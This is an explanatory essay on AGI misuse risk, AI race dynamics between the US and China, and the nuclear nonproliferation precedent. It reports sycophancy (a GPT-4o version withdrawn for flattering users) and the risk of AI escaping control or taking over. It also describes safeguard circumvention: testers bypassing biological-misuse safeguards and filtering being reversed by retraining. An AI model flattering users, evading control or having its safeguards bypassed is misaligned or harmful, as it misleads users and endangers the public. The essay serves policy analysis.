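Hacking needs no laboratory, so physical bottlenecks offer much less protection against it. Even so, the largest recent trial found that AI helped only a little. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack sequences, with or without AI. On the easiest sequence, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most at the start, when they were learning the basics and might otherwise have given up.

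This trial is less informative about AGI than the biology trials are, because an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, leaving its user mainly to choose the target. UK AISI found that by late 2025 the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. They had also begun to complete some tasks that normally require a person with ten years' experience. In 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, and that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months.

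Open-weight models have been weaker at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. That was higher than the score of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a network, but according to The Decoder, it still trails the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

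AGI would probably let non-experts carry out cyberattacks as well as experts can. Even a group that could run only a few copies of it would no longer need to employ a hacker.

### What Moonshot's removal of hacking data achieved

A developer can try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

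| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, which may explain why the removal did so little. Finding a flaw to exploit it takes many of the same skills as finding it to fix it, so a developer can't remove one ability and keep all of the other. Anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model on hacking material again.

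Removing training data might work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is more specialised. UK AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while leaving benign ones intact, but is unsure how precise or effective the technique is in practice. Retraining can also undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who used an AI coding agent to reverse this kind of filtering in a specialised biology model within a weekend. Refusals are no more durable than filtering. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that users had altered to remove refusals.

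Moonshot gave up some ability and a rival still scored higher, so its restraint did little good. Another developer, Reflection, judged its own release against what was already public. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to produce a statistically significant result. It is reasonable for one company to ask how much risk its release adds, but if every company does this, small increases could add up to a large one.

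### Who would want to do it

Very few people want to kill on a large scale. Criminals mostly want money, and most violent political movements want supporters, whom a pandemic would kill along with everyone else. There have been exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It then released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. AGI would make the most difference to groups like Aum, which had the intent but not enough skill.

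In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases show that people ask AI for this kind of help, but they don't establish how many of those people meant harm, because the same research can often serve medicine or defence.

Whether any holder of AGI would want to do harm depends on how many holders there are. If only five governments had it, there might be no one who wanted mass death, but with thousands of holders there almost certainly would be. Intent alone isn't enough to cause harm, however. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian argues in reply to Chan that the worst risks arise when AI's help coincides with other weaknesses, such as poor laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

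### Whom threats can deter

A state with cities, an economy and leaders who expect to remain in power has a lot to lose from retaliation. AGI could make such a state much more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list possible weapons, including systems that locate hidden submarines and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys another country's critical infrastructure. But the attacker would know that the victim could retaliate. As long as others can identify the attacker and strike back, the misuse argument gives little reason to fear catastrophe from such a state, although the state might still bully its neighbours.

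AGI could weaken both conditions. Chan warns that a non-state group might disguise an attack on one country as the work of another, and a state could do the same. As more states and groups acquire AGI, a victim has more suspects to consider, and a government can more easily deny responsibility.

A state is harder to deter when its leaders expect to lose a war or be executed after a coup, because they may think an enemy has nothing left to threaten them with. A normally cautious government can reach this position within weeks, so nobody can tell in advance which countries could safely have AGI. Such a government would probably threaten an attack before launching one, because the threat might save it. A contagious disease would be a poor weapon because it would spread to the government's own people, but a cyberattack on foreign power grids would not have that drawback.

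Washington and Beijing could themselves make a state desperate by trying to keep AGI from it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that leaders who fear a rival's breakthrough may turn to sabotage or attacks on data centres. A smaller country that already had AGI when it was attacked would have both a reason and the means to retaliate.

A group with no territory is hard to deter, because it has no capital to attack and some of its members may welcome death. But it still needs money, buildings and usually a country that tolerates it, and other states can threaten that country. After al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001, the United States overthrew the Taliban government that had sheltered the group, which gave other governments a reason not to shelter such groups. Threatening a host works only if the host knows the group is there, and a dozen people with a few rented chips could escape notice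 in almost any country, including the United States and China.

Governments therefore have to stop such groups from getting the means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the great powers deter each other and cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biological weapons. Controls on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but state programmes can mostly get around these controls, so governments have to deter those programmes instead. The safety case for a joint restriction is strongest against small groups and cornered states, and much weaker against ordinary governments, which are most of the potential newcomers.

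### Whether defences could keep pace

An AGI that finds a software flaw can also help fix it. The software's owner has some advantages over an attacker because it has the source code, can test the system openly and can send one fix to every customer. Anthropic relied on these advantages when it shared Claude Mythos with selected organisations first. But many hospitals and small companies take months to install updates, and an attacker only has to find one that hasn't installed the fix.

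In biology, AI could help health agencies detect outbreaks earlier and design treatments faster. *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on Portside by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes AI as changing both everyday public health work and disease surveillance. Yet physical bottlenecks slow defenders as well as attackers. An attacker has to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to millions of people, and better ideas speed up only part of that work.

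Defenders have the best chance when they get a capability first. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily get it. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer. AISI's experts needed only ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but over seven hours for another model released six months later. They have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, so safeguards can delay misuse but not prevent it. Open models currently lag closed ones by roughly four to eight months, a buffer that might be long enough to fix the most important software but not to prepare for a pandemic.

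Some people want to spread AGI more widely to improve defence. They argue that if thousands of institutions had it, each could find its own weaknesses, and society would learn from small incidents before it faced a large one. A single faulty or compromised system would also do less damage. This argument is persuasive for software, where many small defenders can't afford security staff, but much less so for biology, where the first successful attack might be large.

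Defenders can also benefit from an AGI they don't own. A hospital can check its software with one that runs in someone else's data centre, though the supplier decides what help to give. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and filters that can't tell an attacker from a defender would obstruct both. An open model that someone has altered to stop it refusing requests will answer both.

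### Why a smaller state might want its own AGI

Most governments that want AGI would want it for the same reasons as the United States and China, such as economic growth, medicine and defence. If those two countries jointly restricted it, other governments would depend on them for the most important technology of the time. Those governments might reasonably see this dependence as a greater danger than terrorism, because a supplier could raise prices, demand votes at the United Nations or switch off the service in a crisis.

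The events of 2026 give other states reason for concern. Almost 180 countries had no organisation that could use Mythos to repair its software, and in June the American export order cut off users abroad from models they had not misused. A small state with its own AGI, even one a year behind the leading systems, could not lose access to it through another country's export order.

Qi argues that many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and misinformation and lack the means to enforce rules against them. He wants the United States and China to work together to build up other countries' capacity, not exclude them from the technology. Excluding them would also make a restriction harder to maintain, because their governments would have more reason to steal weights, buy smuggled chips or support a developer elsewhere that published its models.

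The United States and China could offer other governments guaranteed access to AGI in return for not building their own. This would work for many ordinary uses. But other states would fully trust the guarantee only if neither supplier could withdraw the service, and paid access is safer than handing over the weights because the suppliers can withdraw it.

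## Why two rivals might race when both would be safer going slowly

A small state that worries about depending on someone else's AGI can hope for a fair supplier. The United States and China regard each other as rivals, so neither can count on the other to supply AGI fairly. Each therefore has a strong reason to get AGI first, even if hurrying makes a disaster more likely.

### The case for racing

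Many people who favour racing accept that AGI is dangerous but think that coming second would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, disagree, but they begin by setting out the reasoning for racing, which has four assumptions:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority in technology and other respects to dominate the world.
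3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, losing the race could be permanent, because a government with that much power could stop anyone else from building a competing AGI. Even a small lead might be enough to win. Once AI can do AI research, a country six months ahead could use its AGI to build a better one, use that to build another, and be years ahead by the time its rival finished its first.

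Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

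Safety can also be an argument for racing. A country two years ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, while a country two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy American lead partly for this reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that research on making AI do what its developers intend may require very capable models, both to study and to help with the work. If so, slowing everyone down would slow safety research too. This argument works only if the leader actually pauses and uses its lead to work on safety, and it would have to do so just when AGI seemed closest.

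A clear winner could also set the terms on which others got AGI. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. On this view, the way to limit how many countries have AGI is to win the race first and cooperate afterwards.

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress that rivals could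 observe would shorten this period of uncertainty before AGI. AGI itself might then help leaders predict how an adversary would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Kreps's argument supports speed only when governments are also open with one another. They would need to see one another's test results and the size of their training runs, which racing countries have strong reasons to hide. Kreps accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival kept secrets. The paper also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, much less of the murky period is left to shorten.

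### A model with two countries and one choice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started the mathematical study of AI races with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team wins even if its AI then causes a disaster. The danger rises when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about their own and each other's progress. The last result counts against Kreps's hope that openness would calm the contest.

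*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses an even simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk, without knowing what the other will choose. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

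Abraham and colleagues use only letters, so these values are illustrative: *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries go slowly, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − *c*, or 76 − *c*, and its slower rival can expect 44 − *c*. If both accelerate, each can expect 60 − *c*. The table gives one country's expected payoff when *c* is 10 and when it is 30.

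| This country's choice | The other goes slowly | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost 10: go slowly** | 60 | 34 |
| **Cost 10: accelerate** | 66 | 50 |
| **Cost 30: go slowly** | 60 | 14 |
| **Cost 30: accelerate** | 46 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the other goes slowly, and 50 instead of 34 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to go slowly wouldn't help on its own, because each country would gain by breaking it.

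When the cost is 30, a country whose rival is going slowly should go slowly too, because accelerating would cut its payoff from 60 to 46. Going slowly together is now stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating and only 14 by going slowly. Babic and Wong (Fortune, 2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up goes after the rabbit.

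A country that accelerates can expect an extra prize of (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which here is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below 16 and a problem of trust if it is above 16.

How much the two countries need to trust each other depends on the cost. With the same numbers, going slowly always lowers a country's expected prize by 16, and it avoids the cost only if the other country goes slowly too. Caution is therefore the better choice when the cost, multiplied by the probability that the other country will also be cautious, is more than 16. A country needs to be at least 80 per cent confident in its rival's caution if the cost is 20, 53 per cent if it is 30, and 16 per cent if it is 100.

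Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In this model, that is true only if the cost is high enough and each side trusts the other enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, includes the trust condition, writing that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

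*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a catastrophe both sides would suffer cancels out of their decisions, so fear of being beaten drives both to race. In the model above, this holds only for a country that expects its rival to accelerate, because it faces the shared risk either way. If a country expects its rival to be cautious, its own decision determines whether the risk arises at all.

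The result depends heavily on the assumption that one reckless country creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second might add to it. Suppose each country that accelerates adds half of the harm. If the total harm is 30, accelerating alone yields 61, slightly more than mutual caution, so both countries race. If it is 40, a country does better by going slowly even when its rival races, getting 24 instead of 20, so trust no longer matters. The truth is probably somewhere between one country creating all the risk and each creating half. One AGI that escaped human control could harm everyone, so a second might add little to that danger, but two careless labs would give thieves more to steal.

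### When the race lasts for years

Governments can change course as they learn what their rivals are doing, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. The countries could agree to go slowly on the understanding that if either ever accelerated, both would accelerate from then on.

This threat can work even when the loss from racing is only 10 and a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given round, and racing and going slowly bring the same profits until then. A country that cheats gains an average of 1.6 from its better chance of winning in that round, but it starts a race in which it loses 10. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5 per cent.

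A round is effectively the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. A truce might last until AGI was very close if inspectors could discover a secret training run within a month, but it might fail much sooner if discovery took two years. Early gains also make cheating more tempting. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, the truce would fail if accelerating alone for one round brought an extra 10 in sales or military power.

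Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive helps the two countries cooperate. If both knew which round would be the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

Root is less optimistic about repetition. In Root's basic game, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Competition intensifies when Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and intensifies further with the option of a pre-emptive strike. Playing the game repeatedly also makes matters worse, so more years of dealing with each other may not lead the two powers to cooperate. Only the shared risks mentioned earlier, such as proliferation, encourage cooperation.

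Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern with two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing can continue indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

### Which dangers give them a reason to cooperate

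Chase and Marcellino (2025), also at RAND, examined American and Chinese incentives across five security problems that AGI could create: powerful new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. A new weapon or a stronger economy is most valuable to a country when its rival has nothing similar, so both are reasons to race. But both countries would suffer from terrorism, an uncontrollable AI, or an accidental war.

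RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter introducing the paper, reports Chase and Marcellino's view that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. They don't expect this cooperation to happen by itself, and they call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" that starts now.

The two rivals can keep AGI from terrorists while racing each other, but to reduce the risk of losing control of it, they would probably have to slow down, at least long enough to test each model.

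Cooperation against terrorists could make racing more attractive. Suppose that half of the loss of 30 comes from other people stealing or copying hurried models, and that a joint restriction prevents this half. Racing would then bring a loss of only 15, less than the gain of 16, so mutual caution would no longer be stable. If the countries were already racing, the restriction would raise each one's payoff from 30 to 45. But if they had been going slowly, it could start a race and lower their payoffs from 60 to 45. The two powers are not firmly committed to going slowly now, so the restriction still looks worth having, but it would be a mistake to expect it to end the race.

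### Would winning bring dominance?

The case for racing depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country still benefits from AGI. Someone who expects the winner to conquer or permanently dominate the loser would give second place a large negative value. If *B* were −400 instead of 20, the expected gain from accelerating would rise from 16 to 100, and only an enormous risk of catastrophe could justify caution.

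James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that coming second in a race to AGI would not be that bad for a country with nuclear weapons. To conquer such a country safely, the winner would have to destroy almost all of its weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly every missile it fired back. AGI might help design such an attack, but nobody could test it under real conditions beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country that was far ahead in wealth and conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

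The argument is convincing about AGI, which would still need factories, sensors and time. Rendall and colleagues think it is less convincing about superintelligence. They compare humans trying to predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't support racing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI that could overcome every other source of national power.

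Fearon's argument is also mainly about conquest. A country with a strong nuclear deterrent could still lose export markets and allies to a rival with better AI, or hostile propaganda could tear its politics apart. Bauschard points out that a slightly better model doesn't cause this by itself, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also matter. The length of the lead matters too. It is hard to see how a country could turn a lead of several months into permanent control unless AI research sped up enormously in that time.

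Second place is also less bad for a country that is good at using other people's inventions, as China may be, given its focus on practical applications. If that raised *B* from 20 to 60, accelerating would gain China only 8, and caution could be stable even at a cost of 10. American policies that deny China chips or access to American models may slow it down, but they also make second place worse and so give China more reason to race. If Washington wanted China's help in keeping AGI from everyone else, it would probably have to share some of the benefits with it.

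### Do both governments see the same game?

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries agree about the risks. Suppose instead that Washington puts the harm from racing at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30. Washington accelerates no matter what Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, accelerates too, so one unworried government is enough to start a race. Both could even put the harm at 30 and still race if each thought the other put it at 10.

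Talks about risk could help even if they produced no promises, because two governments that both fear AGI gain from knowing that the other fears it too. But rivals are listening to AI developers and officials, who often have reason to talk more about the benefits of winning than the dangers of racing.

Mistaken beliefs could also lead to war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that adversaries could take extreme preventive action against the United States if they believed AI might make it dominant, even if AI never could. They suggest that the United States make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries.

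Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

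The size of the gap between the countries also affects these calculations. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a contest for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, because the rivals can get the technology at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power. A truce between equals would be fairer, but it might also be harder to keep, because a little cheating is more likely to decide a close race than a lopsided one.

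### Does racing cause the accidents it risks?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, the others have a reason to attack before that country builds it. An AI powerful enough to defeat a rival state might also be powerful enough to escape its developers' control, and whoever did control it could use it against their own country's democracy. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust problem like the stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

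Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by listing several catastrophes that racing makes more likely, each at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. These include a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, an attempt by a person or group to use AGI for world domination, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that together cause a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually behave well. Since these have different causes, a sceptic who rules out one still has to deal with the others. But listing these risks doesn't show that their total is large, so whether the harm from racing should be 10 or 30 in the model is still a matter of judgement.

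Rendall and colleagues also object to treating the rival's choice as fixed. Racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but a country can influence what its opponent does. An American crash programme would give China a reason to start its own, and Americans who had predicted a Chinese race would then appear to have been right. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States has more to lose by racing than supporters of a race usually acknowledge.

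There is some evidence that competition makes developers less careful. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, found that outside testers typically had a few days or weeks to examine a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Better testing methods could explain some of the saved time, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

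Haste could also help AGI spread to others. Brundage judged that the leading companies were far from able to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. Strict security slows researchers down, so a lab in a hurry will be tempted to put it off. If a thief copied the model, the lab would lose the lead it had taken risks to get, and another party would have AGI. But racing also gives a company more reason to protect its secrets, and a government that feared theft might force it to.

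Most of this evidence comes from competition among American companies, so it shows little about how much of the haste is due to China. Gan describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which an industry split among more firms devotes more of its fixed resources to speed. A truce between Washington and Beijing would leave OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the same customers, unless the two governments also made their own companies slow down.

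*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Governments might behave differently, since they have advisers and much more to lose. But if they behave the same way, a large American lead would give the United States time for safety work while making China less careful, and an accident in China could still harm both countries.

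## How rivals restricted nuclear weapons together, and whether AI allows it

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to use against each other while working together to keep other countries from building any. This is the closest precedent for two rivals racing while jointly restricting everyone else. They took more than 20 years to agree on those restrictions, and a more ambitious attempt failed first.

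### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and could inspect any country. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working.

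The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls. This would have ended the American monopoly in return for a promise not to build bombs, while Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December 1946, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Baruch's plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

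Both proposals called for mutual restraint, but each government wanted the other to take the risk first. The later arrangement required much less of them, since both kept their weapons and went on building more. An agreement to freeze American and Chinese AI while one country was ahead would run into Baruch's problem, but a joint restriction on other countries could go ahead without solving it.

### Why the superpowers stopped sharing

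In the 1950s, rivalry led both superpowers to abandon secrecy and begin sharing nuclear technology with allied states such as France and China, according to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019). Soviet attempts to shame Washington helped prompt President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear energy. Washington hoped to keep its client states loyal and win new ones. Colgan and Miller show that the Soviet Union then tried to outdo the American offer with a programme of its own. Soon afterwards the two countries helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

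Allies with nuclear weapons proved harder to manage. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China had already fallen out with Moscow when it tested one in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that this experience turned both superpowers against proliferation. The superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting selected client states have the bomb.

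In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that eight countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he expected many others to follow as the cost fell. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968.

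### How the collusion worked

Coe and Vaynman think the NPT needed both coercion and willing cooperation. Scholars used to explain it by one or the other, either as a cartel in which the nuclear powers forced an unequal deal on everyone else, or as a grand bargain in which countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for benefits. In Coe and Vaynman's account, most governments preferred a world with few nuclear states and would comply if others did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers were able to coerce them only because there were so few.

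Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. They pressed reluctant states to sign, responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, and refused to help or reassure governments that wanted a bomb. In return, each gained more obedient allies, shared the burden of enforcement, and had some assurance that when it punished a country, its rival wouldn't take advantage by courting that country.

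Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, gives a simple model of what it takes to win a country over. Suppose that two neighbours are rivals. Having a bomb when the other doesn't is worth *z*, and building one costs *c*. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. A country joins if

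*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The more bitter a country's rivalry, the more persuasion it needs. Offering every country the same reward would be wasteful, because the superpowers would have to make it large enough for the most reluctant one. Imagine ten countries, of which seven need a reward of 1, two need 4 and one needs 10. Offering all ten a reward of 10 would take 100 in total. If the superpowers instead gave nine countries treaty benefits worth 1, gave the two that need 4 an extra 3 each, and left the tenth outside, the total would be 15, plus the resources needed to punish the tenth.

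Verdier treats the superpowers as a single player. If they had competed, both would have found it harder to influence their clients. For example, if Washington had threatened a client with a sanction worth 4, the client could have asked Moscow for aid worth 3, and Washington would have had to add another 3 to get the same result.

### Pressure on allies and payment to everyone else

Washington used both promises and threats on its allies. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and suggests that American protection may not have been enough to stop it without a threat to withdraw that protection. When South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the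 country. The deal collapsed, and Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in 1975–76. Eastern European governments accepted Soviet nuclear protection and, with the possible exception of Romania, didn't pursue weapons of their own.

The superpowers also made concessions to each other. Moscow feared that NATO's plans for sharing control of nuclear weapons would give West Germany a say in their use. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* treats the 1964–66 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear sharing as one of its main cases, and finds such cooperation more likely when it doesn't seem important which side gains more materially.

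Countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Verdier notes that the superpowers never kept the promise on disarmament, and that this has caused trouble at every review conference. For many countries the most valuable benefit was that their neighbours also stayed without nuclear weapons. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a weapon fairly quickly, but that its decision would depend on West Germany.

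The NPT did not stop nuclear exporters from competing for customers. After India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first members, in 1975, were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada, and dozens more countries have joined since. Until 1977, the superpowers also had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel, which they used to demand full inspections even from buyers that hadn't signed the NPT, so staying outside the treaty no longer meant lighter inspections.

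### What it achieved and who got through

Sechser, in *Sharing the Bomb*, gives the dates up to 1990 in this table.

| By | States with nuclear weapons | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | United States |
| 1949 | 2 | Soviet Union |
| 1952 | 3 | Britain |
| 1960 | 4 | France |
| 1964 | 5 | China |
| 1980 | 8 | Israel, India and South Africa |
| 1990 | 9 | Pakistan |
| 2026 | 9 | South Africa disarmed, North Korea joined |

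Four of McNamara's eight countries never built a bomb. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) gives an estimate that about 40 countries could build one today, and nine have. Proliferation slowed less before 1990 than the forecast suggests, because a new nuclear state still appeared every six or seven years. But by then far more countries could build a bomb. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, though earlier studies had found otherwise.

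Most of the countries that built nuclear weapons despite these restrictions were useful to a superpower. The United States tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, then persuaded each not to test a weapon or announce that it had one. Bell et al. (2023) count these deals among the achievements of American nonproliferation policy. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, collect less admiring reviews of this history. One quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, saying of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The Soviet Union likewise did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because India was a useful counterweight to China.

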